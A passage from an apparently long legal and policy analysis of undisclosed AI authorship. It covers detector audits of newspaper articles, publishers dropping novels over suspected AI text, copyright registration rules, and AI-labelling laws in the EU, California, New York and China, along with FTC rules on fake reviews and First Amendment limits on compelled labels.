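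All of these figures depend on one detector, Pangram, and two of the researchers, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, founded the company that sells it. That is a reason for care, but false positives on purely human text probably don't explain the result. The company claims that Pangram wrongly flags one human text in 10,000. At that rate, fewer than 20 of the nearly 17,000 flagged articles would be mistakes. If the true rate were 1%, about 1,700 would be mistakes, and the AI share would fall from 9% to about 8%. The detector could also have missed AI articles that somebody had rewritten.

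The category of "partly" AI-generated text is a bigger problem. Pangram flagged most of the research abstracts that AI had only lightly edited, so some of the 95 undisclosed articles may be reporters' own work with light AI editing. Few readers would feel deceived by that. European lawmakers similarly exempted AI text from their labelling rule if a person reviews it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The audit is therefore stronger evidence of widespread undisclosed AI use than of widespread deception.

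In the same audit, opinion pieces in the *Times*, the *Post* and the *Journal* were 6.4 times as likely as those papers' news articles to contain AI-generated text. The rate on their opinion pages rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025, and guest writers used AI far more than staff, according to The Decoder. After the Druckenmiller column, *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a count by the news site Semafor. Pangram classified 10 of the 310 guest columns the three papers had published over the previous month as at least 80% AI, and another 40 as partly AI.

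The detector classed the other 260 columns as human, which surprised Albergotti, who had expected more AI. The *Post* had 17 of the 50 flagged columns and the *Times* at least 12, although both papers forbid their guests to write with AI. The *Journal*, which tolerates it, had at most 21. The count doesn't include how many columns each paper published, so it can't show whether the bans reduced AI use. Some contributors may have broken a promise not to write with AI, or Pangram may have flagged light editing.

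If the audit's sample of 100 is typical, about one unlabelled newspaper article in twelve contains some AI-generated text. Readers who assume that a person wrote an article will therefore usually be right, so an editor who knows that AI wrote one can't yet justify leaving it unlabelled by saying that everyone expects AI.

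## Novels, art and the copyright form

Readers know that the events in a novel never happened, so it can't misinform them the way a bad news story can. If hidden AI authorship matters in fiction, it is because readers and publishers care who wrote the book, or because authorship affects its copyright. In March 2026 Hachette, one of the five biggest American publishers, dropped a horror novel over suspected AI use.

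### The cancellation of *Shy Girl*

Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. Hachette released it in Britain that autumn and planned an American edition for April 2026. Some readers complained online about nonsensical metaphors and repetitive phrasing. In January 2026, Max Spero, co-founder of the AI-detection company Pangram, posted a test result that classed 78% of the text as AI-generated. The New York Times' *AI Is Writing Fiction* (2026) reports that the newspaper ran passages through several detectors and found melodramatic adjectives, gaps in logic and other patterns typical of AI text. About a day after the *Times* approached Hachette, the publisher cancelled the American edition and discontinued the British one, which had sold around 1,800 print copies, according to Newswav's *Horror novel reportedly pulled from publication after suspected use of AI*.

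Ballard denied using AI to write the book. She told the *Times* that an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version had used it, and that she was pursuing legal action. A detector score can't settle this dispute, because even a perfect detector would show only that AI wrote certain sentences, not who put them there. The detector used here may also be wrong about the sentences. Ballard's drafts from before the edit would be much better evidence.

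Hachette didn't need to prove that Ballard had lied. Hachette Book Group's *Author AI FAQ* (2025) reminds authors that they represent in their contracts that the work is "original" to them. It also asks them to give their editor a summary of any AI use in creating the text. Hachette was about to add that duty to its contracts, but Ballard's contract isn't public, so she may or may not have had it. The Authors Guild's *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question* explains that standard publishing contracts include the promise of originality, and that "original" there means created by a human author, as in copyright law. More than a minimal amount of undisclosed AI text may therefore let a publisher end the whole agreement. Breaking such a promise generally doesn't require scienter, so if Ballard's account is true, she could have broken her contract without knowingly deceiving anyone.

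The word "original" is vague in borderline cases. Hachette lets authors use AI to brainstorm characters and research a book, and use Microsoft Word's grammar suggestions, without reporting it. The Guild warns that adopting AI-generated characters wholesale may break the promise. A novelist who asks a chatbot for a villain and keeps most of what it suggests might reasonably think she was brainstorming.

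Hachette's stated reason was its commitment to "original creative expression and storytelling". Rachel Noorda, who studies the book industry, told Publishers Weekly (*While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers*, 2026) that such limits tend to reflect a market position more than an ethical principle. The timing partly supports her, since readers had been complaining for months. The consultant Thad McIlroy found it hard to believe that nobody connected with the book at Hachette had noticed. But online suspicion isn't the actual knowledge that counts under *Escobar*. As with the Deloitte refund, nobody can tell how the company would have reacted without the publicity.

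Publishers also have a legal reason to care, because American copyright doesn't protect AI-generated text, so a rival could copy and sell it. The University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* suggests this was a big part of Hachette's decision. It probably wasn't the whole reason, because Hachette also withdrew the book in Britain, where the law protects some computer-generated works.

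### Two more disputed novels

In July 2026 the agents for Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in Texas, withdrew his crime novel *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body* after Minotaur Books had won it in an auction against 13 other publishers. The deal was reportedly worth more than $2 million (KERA News, *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million after allegations*, 2026). His agents wrote that they had relied on his assurance that he hadn't used AI "in the writing or editorial process", but they could no longer substantiate it (Plagiarism Today, *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations*, 2026). Falade says he used AI for research but not to write the book, and has called the accusations racially motivated.

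Falade's assurance was a much clearer representation than a byline, and the agents had asked for it because the answer mattered to them. But whether it was false depends partly on whether "the writing process" includes research, and he may have thought it didn't. The agents withdrew the book because they couldn't verify that AI hadn't written it, and they never claimed to have proved that it had.

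H.M. Wolfe faced a similar accusation and kept her deal. Simon & Schuster had signed her to a seven-figure, two-book deal after her self-published dystopian romance *Daggermouth* became a bestseller. *The Atlantic* then reported that Pangram had classed about 60% of the book as AI-generated. Computer scientist Mohit Iyyer told the magazine that a score that high was "almost statistically impossible" for a book written entirely by a human, but its reporter acknowledged that there was "no definitive proof", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI book witch hunt* (2026). Wolfe denied the accusation and said that generative AI doesn't belong in the writing process. Her publisher said that she wrote the book and objected to drawing conclusions from software known to produce false positives.

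Wolfe's 60% and Ballard's 78% don't explain the different outcomes, because neither is proof. Some of Wolfe's defenders pointed out that Ballard had admitted there was AI text in her book, whoever put it there, while Wolfe had admitted nothing. The distinction is sensible, because AI text might break the promise of originality even if Ballard's account is true. But her email reached the *Times* late on the day of the cancellation, so her admission can't explain Hachette's decision unless she had told the company earlier.

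Money may also have played a part. Tuhin Chakrabarty, whose research prompted the *Atlantic* article, asked why Simon & Schuster would drop a book that was already a huge success. Dhawan (2026), in *AI writing is A-ok if you’re a billionaire*, points to Wolfe's firm denials, her devoted fans and general doubt about detectors. If sales decide which accusations a publisher acts on, its reaction is poor evidence of what authorship means to its readers.

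### Preferences about how a book was made

Most viewers of Marvel's 2023 television series *Secret Invasion* gave its opening credits little thought until an executive producer revealed that AI had generated the images. Many then called the studio unethical or lazy, although the credits hadn't changed. The law professor Noti-Victor (2025), in *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, explains such reactions through "process preferences", meaning preferences about how something was made rather than about the thing itself. Someone who pays extra for free-range eggs has a process preference, even if she couldn't taste the difference.

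Noti-Victor identifies several such preferences in art. Some people object to AI replacing human workers, and others think human creation makes a work authentic. Fans may also feel attached to a particular artist, and an AI imitation of that artist's voice or style exploits the attachment. Producers have reason to hide AI use because buyers who know about it may value the work less, and because they can lose copyright protection by admitting it. Noti-Victor concludes that hiding AI use stops buyers from making an informed choice. He thinks buyers should be told, though he doesn't consider AI art immoral in itself.

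He accepts that the law needn't protect every preference, so he also argues that this one deserves respect. He thinks art lets people understand themselves and others, but only if a person made it and a person receives it. A reader who finds comfort in a novel about grief may suppose that its author knows what grief is like, which is false if a machine wrote it. Sceptics can reply that the comfort was real, and that many readers of thrillers want only a good plot. Each side may be right about different books, so the case for disclosure seems stronger for a literary novel than for a late instalment of a long detective series. The FTC would need evidence that buyers have the preference, but not a philosophical defence of it.

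### Is a human ghostwriter different?

The law has never required publishers to reveal a ghostwriter. Noti-Victor argues that undisclosed AI raises a problem that hidden human help does not, because consumers regard silence about AI as deceptive and because AI, unlike a ghostwriter, removes the human being on whom art's social value depends.

The Nancy Drew mysteries support him. Several writers wrote them under the pen name Carolyn Keene, and few adults who learn this feel cheated. They might well feel differently if a chatbot had written the books. The writers were also paid, so people worried about jobs have less reason to object.

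The distinction works less well for fans. If an actor puts his name on a novel that a hired writer invented from start to finish, fans who bought it for a glimpse of his imagination don't get one, just as if a machine had written it. If the actor instead plots every scene himself and has an AI system write the sentences, the book contains far more of his imagination than the ghostwritten one, yet Noti-Victor's argument would probably require the publisher to label only this second book. Noti-Victor does separate AI that supplies the creative heart of a work from AI that merely assists, but in a novel both the plot and the prose can be considered the creative heart.

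So his distinction is sound for readers who want some human author, but not for those who want a particular one. Ghostwriting also has the advantage of being customary, as it does with op-eds, but that advantage will weaken if AI-written novels become equally familiar. The argument from shared humanity won't weaken, because it doesn't depend on what readers expect.

### Trademark law doesn't help

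A reader who feels cheated might try to sue under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, which forbids sellers to cause confusion about the "origin" of goods. The Supreme Court ruled out that claim in *Dastar Corp. v. Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp.* (2003). Fox had let the copyright lapse on a 1949 television series based on Dwight Eisenhower's memoir of the Second World War. In 1995 Dastar copied the tapes, cut them to about half their length, added a new opening and title, and sold the videos as its own product. Fox sued over the missing credit.

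The justices held that the "origin" of goods means whoever produced the physical goods for sale, not whoever created the ideas or expression in them. Dastar had made the videos, so it hadn't lied about their origin. Justice Scalia considered the argument that book buyers care more about the author than about the company that printed the book, but he refused to make an exception because that would let creators use trademark law to control works whose copyright had expired. He also thought courts would struggle to trace who had contributed what.

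By the same reading, the publisher that produces a paperback is its origin even if an AI system wrote every word, so a false-origin claim fails even if authorship is material to the buyer. The Court suggested that a seller who misdescribes a work's "nature, characteristics [or] qualities" in its advertising might be liable under another part of the Act. A rival author might try this against a publisher that advertises AI-generated novels as written by humans. Some appeals courts have since refused to let plaintiffs revive disputes over credit in this way, although being machine-made is arguably a characteristic of the text and not just a matter of credit. Readers can't sue under the Act, because it protects commercial interests.

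The FTC could act on readers' behalf. Noti-Victor wants it to pursue cases in which leaving out a work's origins "materially misleads consumers", but it had not yet used its powers against hidden AI authorship, according to The Regulatory Review's *Uncovering Hidden AI in Commercial Artwork*. It would be easy to act against a publisher that prints "written by a human" on an AI-generated novel, but harder if the publisher said nothing about authorship. One romance author, identified as "Coral Hart", reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in one year. Each pen name suggests a writer, but the FTC would still have to show that buyers assumed the writer was human and cared about it.

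### What Amazon asks

Most self-published American books reach readers through Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing. Since September 6, 2023, Amazon has asked publishers on the platform whether a new or revised book contains AI-generated content, according to The Bookseller's *Amazon revises KDP guidelines to compel disclosure of AI content*. The rule covers text, images and translations. Text that an AI created counts as AI-generated even after substantial human editing, as Publishers Weekly's *Amazon Issues New AI Guidelines for Its KDP Platform* reports. Authors don't have to disclose AI-assisted work, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Distinguishes Between AI-Generated And AI-Assisted Content*. Ballard would therefore have had to report chapters that a chatbot rewrote, if she knew about them, but not a spelling check.

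The rule requires publishers to tell Amazon, but not readers. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, examined 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon from 2023 to 2026, none of which disclosed whether it contained AI text. A detector classed 20% of them as more than a quarter AI-generated. Those books earned 12.1% of sales in their first months, and their share of the sample's quarterly sales rose to about 20% by spring 2026. These sales don't show that readers are indifferent to AI authorship, because nobody had told the buyers.

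An author who falsely answers "no" has made an express false statement to Amazon. It is less clear whether the statement is material, because Amazon accepts AI-generated books. It would be material if Amazon limited or removed books on learning that their authors had answered falsely, and the company says it removes content that breaks its guidelines. Materiality is easier to establish at Barnes & Noble, which takes AI-generated books off its website when it discovers them. Its chief executive, James Daunt, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the chain goes to "great lengths" not to sell them.

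### What the copyright form requires

Authors own the copyright in what they write without registering it, but for an American work they normally have to register with the US Copyright Office before they can sue for infringement. Since March 2023, the Office has required applicants to disclose AI-generated material if a work contains more than a minimal amount, exclude that material from their claim, and briefly explain what the human author contributed. According to *When Registering Works Incorporating AI-Generated Material, It Pays to Be Truthful* (Chauvet and Mottahed, 2025), people who registered before then have to check their applications and correct them if necessary.

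The Copyright Office usually accepts what applicants tell it, so it can miss a false answer. It learned from social media that the registered comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* contained AI-generated images. In February 2023 it cancelled the registration and issued a narrower one, which covered the text and the way the applicant had selected and arranged the words and pictures, but not the pictures. The omission therefore mattered only to the claim to the pictures.

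Suppose a novelist writes 26 chapters of a thriller, has an AI system write four more, and registers all 30 as her own. A film studio copies the book, she sues, and the studio finds out about the AI. Under section 411(b) of the copyright statute, she can still sue on an inaccurate registration unless she knew the information was inaccurate when she included it and the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, would have refused registration had the Register known the truth. If the studio alleges both, the judge must ask the Register whether the Office would have refused.

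The Supreme Court interpreted the knowledge requirement in *Unicolors, Inc. v. H&M Hennes & Mauritz, L.P.* (2022). Unicolors, a fabric company, had won a copyright verdict against the clothing chain. H&M argued that the registration was invalid because Unicolors had put 31 designs in one application, which the rules allowed only if it had published them together, and it hadn't. An appeals court ruled that Unicolors only had to know the facts, even if it misunderstood the rule. The Supreme Court rejected that view by six votes to three, holding that a mistake of law can excuse an applicant just as a mistake of fact can. Justice Breyer illustrated the two kinds of mistake with someone who calls a scarlet tanager a cardinal, either because he didn't see its black wings or because he didn't know that cardinals lack them.

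The novelist would be mistaken about the facts if an editor secretly had a chatbot write the four chapters, and about the law if she wrote the prompts herself and sincerely believed that this made her the author. Her registration would survive in either case, though the four chapters would still have no copyright. Breyer warned that judges needn't believe every claim of ignorance. They can consider how complicated the rule is and how experienced the applicant is, and they can treat wilful blindness as knowledge. A large publisher would find it harder than a first-time novelist to persuade a judge that it didn't know the AI rule.

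If she did know, the case would depend on what the Register would have done. This is a but-for test, so a fact that would only have made an examiner read the application more carefully isn't enough. The Register would have refused to register all thirty chapters of the thriller as human work but, as with *Zarya*, would probably have registered 26 of them if the novelist had corrected the form. The studio would argue that the application as filed would have failed, and the novelist would reply that the book would still have been registered. Section 411(b) doesn't make clear which argument is right.

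Still, the Copyright Office is better placed than most deceived parties to say whether it would have acted differently had it known about the AI. It has published its rule, it handled *Zarya* in public, and it gains nothing if either side wins. A publisher might tell a judge that it would have rejected a novel simply because the book had sold badly.

Knowingly misrepresenting a "material fact" in a copyright application is also a crime, with a fine of up to $2,500. Noti-Victor proposes that courts treat a false claim of human authorship as copyright misuse, a doctrine under which owners who overreach can lose the power to enforce even valid rights. The novelist then couldn't stop the studio from copying the 26 chapters she wrote herself. But most novelists never expect to sue anyone, so this threat would matter little to them.

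## Laws that require AI content to be labelled

The copyright form applies only to people who want to register a work. Newer laws in Europe, China and several American states require people to disclose AI content to the public, even if nobody registers it or complains about it. These laws differ most in what triggers the duty, and some apply whether or not the audience would care that AI was used.

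A company that makes hiking boots uses an AI system to write an accurate product description for its website and to make a video advertisement in which a woman who doesn't exist climbs a hill in the boots. The system also writes a testimonial from an invented customer who claims to have walked 500 miles in them, and runs a social media account under the name Dana that chats with hikers and recommends the boots. Few buyers would mind that AI wrote the description, but most would want to know that the testimonial was invented.

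### Europe's rule for unchecked text

Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires "deployers", the people and organisations that use an AI system in their work, to label deep fakes. These are realistic AI images, audio or video that someone could mistake for authentic. Deployers must also label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

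The European Commission (2026) interprets "public interest" broadly in its guidelines on Article 50. The term covers a listed company's reports to investors and a website's article on how diets affect a disease. Opinions count as well as facts, so Druckenmiller's column on the bond market would be covered. Fantasy novels, private letters and a consultant's advice to a client are not covered. Nor are ordinary product descriptions, so the boot company needn't label its own unless they make claims about matters such as health, safety or sustainability.

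Under the guidelines, someone who knows the subject has to review the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. A spelling check or a review by a second AI system isn't enough. The publisher loses the exemption if an AI system makes substantive changes after an editor has approved the article. The publisher should also make public who holds editorial responsibility. A self-published AI-generated book on climate change therefore needs a label if no competent person has reviewed it, while an unreviewed AI-generated fantasy novel doesn't.

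The Act in effect treats AI authorship as immaterial once someone has checked the text and taken responsibility for it, which is close to what Florida and New York decided about court filings. The *Journal* would probably not have to label Druckenmiller's column for European readers if its editors had examined the argument and the facts. But the exemption doesn't help readers who care whose experience they are reading. An editor in Brussels could check every figure in an AI-generated column on hospital staffing, then print it without a label under a retired nurse's name. Readers might then wrongly believe that the column expressed a nurse's own thoughts.

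Human review can remove the duty to label AI-written text, but not the duty to label a deep fake. The *Irish Times* published its article about fake tan before the Act existed. Under the Act, the text would have needed no label if an editor had properly reviewed it. The supposed author's photograph, if AI made it, would have needed one, because the guidelines count a realistic image of a person who could plausibly exist as a deep fake. That duty would probably have fallen on whoever generated the picture, not on the newspaper they fooled, unless they used AI for purely personal purposes, which the Act doesn't cover.

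Content can also be a deep fake without any intention to deceive. Deployers have to consider the audience they can foresee, including children and others who are easier to mislead than the average viewer. The duty is lighter for films and other evidently creative works, where the disclosure mustn't spoil the work. The boot company's hill-walking video doesn't qualify for the lighter duty, because the guidelines exclude synthetic influencers who only demonstrate a sponsored product.

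### What applies now

The labelling duties have applied since August 2, 2026. Amendments that summer, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the date for visible labels. They gave extra time only for a separate duty in Article 50(2), which requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can read. Companies with systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Publishers can't substitute these marks for a visible label, because readers don't see them. Fines can reach 3% of turnover, according to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label*.

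A code of practice sets out practical steps for both duties. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes it as voluntary, and in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance. Publishers without a newsroom's established procedures can also use the code to show that a text has had real human review. But the summer amendments state that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory has complied, so a regulator can still find against a publisher that follows the code.

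The European Commission approved the guidelines on July 20, two weeks before the duties began, but they did not yet apply. According to the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they could apply only after formal adoption in every official language. By November 5, the web page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and offered 23 language versions.

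### California's bot law

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, applies much more narrowly. It covers automated online accounts whose posts or actions are all, or nearly all, not the work of a person. Using one to communicate with someone in California is unlawful if the user intends to mislead that person about its artificial identity, in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication. The user must also be trying to bring about a sale or influence a vote. A user who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable.

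This law lists the situations in which deception is material. The legislature assumed that deception matters when someone is buying or voting, so a court doesn't have to ask how much it mattered to a particular victim. The law doesn't cover a bot that poses as a widower in a support group only to keep people talking, however much the group's members would care that it was a bot.

The law is narrower still because it requires deception about "content". The company has a serious problem if Dana claims to have worn the boots for 500 miles. But if she gives correct prices and sizes and only lets hikers assume that she is a person, the company can argue that it deceived nobody about the content of her messages. The FTC's general test for deception has no such requirement, and Dana's identity alone could mislead a buyer who trusts a fellow hiker more than a shop.

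Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires AI systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless that is already obvious. This applies whatever Dana wants and whether or not she tells the truth. The guidelines extend the rule to AI agents, which carry out tasks on someone's behalf. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), an agent must also identify the person it acts for and repeat the disclosure at key steps such as authorisation. A regulator can check compliance by looking at the conversation, whereas a Californian prosecutor would have to prove what Dana's owner knew and intended.

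### New York's synthetic performers

New York's law on synthetic performers in advertising took effect on June 9, 2026. As quoted in Manatt's *New York Synthetic Performer Law*, it covers figures created by AI or other software to give the impression of a human performer who isn't recognisable as any real one. An advertiser that actually knows its advertisement contains such a figure must disclose this conspicuously, even if the advertisement isn't misleading and buyers wouldn't care. The duty applies to any company whose advertisements are shown to New Yorkers, wherever it is based, as Crowell & Moring's *Synthetic Performers, Real Consequences* (2026) points out.

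The penalty under New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law doesn't define a violation, so it's unclear whether a video shown on fifty websites counts once or fifty times, according to Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect*. The total for a large advertiser could therefore be trivial or substantial. Audio advertisements are exempt, and so are advertisements for films, games and similar works if the synthetic performer appears in the work in the same way. A recognisable AI copy of a real actor isn't a synthetic performer. Protzmann (2026), in *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law*, calls it a digital replica, which raises separate legal problems.

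The New York attorney general's office said it was already receiving complaints from citizens, who can't sue advertisers under the law. Bloomberg Law reported this, and Net Influencer's *New York AI Disclosure Law Draws First Complaints* summarises the report. *AI Content Transparency Is Moving From Optional to Expected* reports four complaints and names two of the companies, the clothing brand Athletifreak and the eyewear maker Bloobloom. Its byline, "By Ray with my favorite human, Benjamin Scott", suggests that an AI wrote it, so the count needs confirming. Neither article reports a finding that any company broke the law.

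Robert Freund, an advertising lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that it isn't obvious anyone is "deceived in a way that matters" just because a figure in an advertisement isn't real. He has a point about the boot video, since viewers know that actors in advertisements are paid to look happy. If the boots look the way they do in the shop, an artificial hiker makes little difference.

Synthetic influencers are different, because followers may take their advice. The Star's *An Amish avatar and an AI monk are pitching supplements* (2026) describes Melanskia, an AI-generated Amish woman with more than 300,000 Instagram followers. She warns them about shop-bought food and recommends an untested supplement that costs almost $50 a jar. Followers may trust her because they think she lives the way she recommends. New York's law would require much the same disclosure for her as for the hiker, although she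 misleads people far more.

New York's law is also meant to protect actors' jobs. Governor Kathy Hochul presented it as a measure for workers as well as consumers, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA welcomed it as a way to limit how far performers are replaced. A label can serve that purpose even if buyers don't need the information, for instance by embarrassing companies into hiring people.

Hawaii enacted a nearly identical law in July 2026, and California followed with SB 1050. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation End of Session Check-In* lists the bill as signed and notes that it applies only when an advertisement "prominently" features a synthetic performer. That limit partly addresses a complaint about New York's law from Samantha Rothaus, another advertising lawyer, who asked whether a crowd in the background or a shot of part of a body would need a disclosure. The California Senate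 Judiciary Committee described an early version of SB 1050 that suggested the wording "no human performer is depicted" and treated a violation as false advertising.

### China's labels for everything

China's labelling measures, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued in March 2025, took effect that September. They cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes that AI has generated, whatever the subject or purpose. Services that generate content must put a hidden label in the file's metadata that gives the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. Chatbots, writing tools, voice cloners and other services that could confuse the public must also add a label that people can see or hear, such as a line at the start or end of a text.

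Platforms that carry the content must check the metadata of uploads. If they find a hidden label, they must tell viewers that AI generated the content. If the metadata has no label but the user declares that AI was involved, they mark the content as possibly AI-generated. If there is no label or declaration but the platform detects other signs of AI, they mark it as suspected AI-generated content. Users who post AI content must declare it and use the platform's labelling tool. Nobody may maliciously delete, forge or hide a label. A service can give a user a copy without the visible label on request, but it must first make clear that the user is now responsible for labelling it, and must keep a record for at least six months.

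China's measures require a label on all four of the boot company's jobs, and the label on the accurate product description would be much the same as the one on the invented customer. A competent editor's approval can remove the duty to label in Europe, but not in China. The measures set no minimum share of AI text, so a writer who accepted three suggested sentences has to guess whether her article needs a label. A platform's software could also mark an honest writer's prose as suspected AI content, just as Turnitin flagged Newby's essay.

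### The FTC and invented customers

The FTC has no general rule requiring labels on AI content and instead applies its ordinary test for deception. Its advice on endorsements has covered artificial people since 2023, when it extended the term "endorser" to whatever "appears" to be an individual, according to JD Supra's *Virtual Influencers 2.0*. Chambers' *Advertising and Marketing 2025* (2025) explains that advertisers mustn't imply that a synthetic character's experience with a product is real, and should disclose that the character is AI-generated if that is material to consumers. The FTC told the news site Mashable that a synthetic person who gives a testimonial or claims expertise "may be deceptive", according to Scott.

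In 2024 the agency went further and adopted a rule on reviews and testimonials, which took effect that October. A business may not write, create or sell a consumer review or testimonial that materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience was. It also may not buy or spread such a review if it knew or should have known that the review was false. Knowing violations can cost up to $53,088 each, according to *Brands Secretly Deploy AI Influencers to Mimic Authentic Reviews*.

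The review by the invented customer who walked 500 miles clearly breaks this rule, and would even if a copywriter had made her up. A real customer who gives a chatbot her notes and posts the review it writes doesn't break the rule, because she exists and did wear the boots. So the rule protects the facts that make a review useful, regardless of who wrote the words. It might not have covered *Sports Illustrated*'s Drew Ortiz, because it concerns consumers and celebrities and he was presented as a magazine's product reviewer, but the general law on deception still would have.

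The FTC has been less consistent about companies that sell the tools. In 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of generating detailed reviews with material claims that were unrelated to what the user had typed. Twenty-four subscribers had each produced more than 10,000 reviews, according to Holland & Hart's *FTC Crackdown on Influencers*. Rytr agreed to an order banning it from offering a review generator. In December 2025 the FTC, under new leadership, set the order aside as an undue burden on AI innovation. The rule against fake reviews remains in force, so a business that posts them is still liable.

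### How far American governments can compel a label

The First Amendment limits laws that make people speak as well as laws that restrict what they say. Judges can set conditions on the papers lawyers file with them, but legislators have less freedom to regulate speech to the public, though they have the most with advertising. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require advertisers to add factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

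That seems to favour New York, because "this advertisement contains a synthetic performer" is short and factual. But in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court blocked a notice that California required of unlicensed pregnancy centres, partly because the state's justification was purely hypothetical. Freund's doubt about whether synthetic performers harm anyone could therefore become a constitutional argument against New York's law. The state would then have to show a real risk that viewers would be misled, so materiality would matter even though the law leaves it out.

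Two older rulings on food labels reached opposite results. Vermont once required labels on milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone, although federal regulators had found no significant difference in the milk. In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), the federal appeals court that also covers New York blocked the law, holding that consumer curiosity alone couldn't justify requiring even an accurate statement. In 2014 the appeals court in Washington upheld labels showing the country where meat came from. It held that preventing deception isn't the only good reason to require a factual label, and it cited the long history of such labels and consumers' interest in them. AI labels similarly respond to consumers' preferences about how something was made. New York could also cite its interest in actors' jobs, but no court appears to have decided whether that is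 enough.

Laws that require labels are much harder to defend outside advertising. Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax, and in 1995 the Supreme Court ruled for her because it considered an author's choice to stay anonymous part of free speech. Someone who signs an AI-generated op-ed isn't anonymous, but a law requiring them to describe how they wrote it would, like Ohio's, dictate part of what they publish. For this reason, courts would probably strike down an American version of Article 50(4) that applied to newspaper columns.

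The best-known ruling on an AI disclosure law concerned political satire. In 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. California then passed a law against "materially deceptive" election content, which allowed satire only with a label in letters as large as the largest other text in the video. Kohls argued that the label would fill the whole screen. Judge John Mendez agreed that a label of that size would drown out the joke. He blocked most of the law that October and struck it down in August 2025. Limiting the law to "materially deceptive" content was not enough for it to survive, because political speech gets far stronger protection than advertising.

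### The federal effort to override state laws

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation on December 11, 2025, the same day New York enacted its law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026) notes. The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state AI laws, including those that may compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment, and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that keep them.

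The order left it unclear whether federal law would override New York's, according to Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *New York Regulates AI-Generated and Posthumous Images* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state statute. That takes an act of Congress, or a ruling that the statute conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. New York's law took effect on schedule six months later, and Hawaii and California passed theirs despite the order. For now, the boot company should assume it has to comply.

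### A duty for everything or a test for harm

The table applies each law to the company's four jobs. It assumes that no human editor has reviewed any of the work.

| | EU Article 50 | California bot law | New York | China | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate product description | No visible label | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Label | Disclose only if silence materially misleads |
| Video of an invented hiker | Label | Doesn't apply | Label | Label | Disclose only if silence materially misleads |
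| Written testimonial about 500 miles | No visible label, but other EU law bans fake reviews | Doesn't apply unless a bot posts it | Doesn't apply | Label | Banned |
| Dana's truthful recommendations | Disclose | Arguably doesn't apply | Doesn't apply to text chat | Label | Disclose only if silence materially misleads |

China's rule is the easiest for the company to follow, because it doesn't have to survey its customers or ask a lawyer what they would infer. It is also the least informative, because if every product description carries a label, the label can't help a shopper spot the invented customer. The Supreme Court worried about this kind of "avalanche of trivial information" in *TSC*. Under a broad duty, people would still argue about borderline cases, because they would have to decide how much AI help makes a text AI-generated. That becomes harder as word processors suggest more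 of what people write.

A materiality test places the burden on harmful cases, but people argue about it only after the harm has happened. The FTC would need evidence of what Dana's followers assumed, and the company might sell thousands of pairs before the FTC had any. The test also gives firms little guidance in advance, so a cautious company might label everything, while a dishonest one might disclose nothing and bet that nobody can prove what customers cared about.

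The most workable laws settle materiality beforehand for a few well-understood situations. Under the FTC's review rule, for example, nobody has to prove from scratch that shoppers care whether a reviewer exists, although the rule keeps the word "materially" to exclude trivial cases. Europe's duty to label AI text on matters of public interest is a weaker example because it exempts text that a person has reviewed, and readers can't see whether that happened. A regulator who suspects that an editor only glanced at an article will have to ask for records and argue about them, much as a court would.

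Under Utah's 2024 law, as amended in 2025, a business that uses generative AI to deal with a consumer generally has to say so when the consumer clearly asks. This resembles the second test in the Restatement, because a person who asks has told the business that the answer matters to them. The rule would work well for Dana, whose followers can ask her directly, but not for a video or a printed testimonial, because viewers and readers can't ask.

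## Does knowing that AI wrote it change what people do?

Under Utah's law, consumers have to ask to find out whether they are dealing with an AI. Most people never ask, so a court or regulator has to estimate how they would have reacted to the answer. Researchers measure this reaction by giving the same text to two randomly chosen groups and telling only one that AI wrote it. Because the words are identical, any consistent difference between the groups comes from the label. The label usually lowers trust, ratings or price, a drop called the disclosure penalty. This penalty shows up clearly in what people say about a text but less reliably in what they do.

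### Trust in the person who discloses

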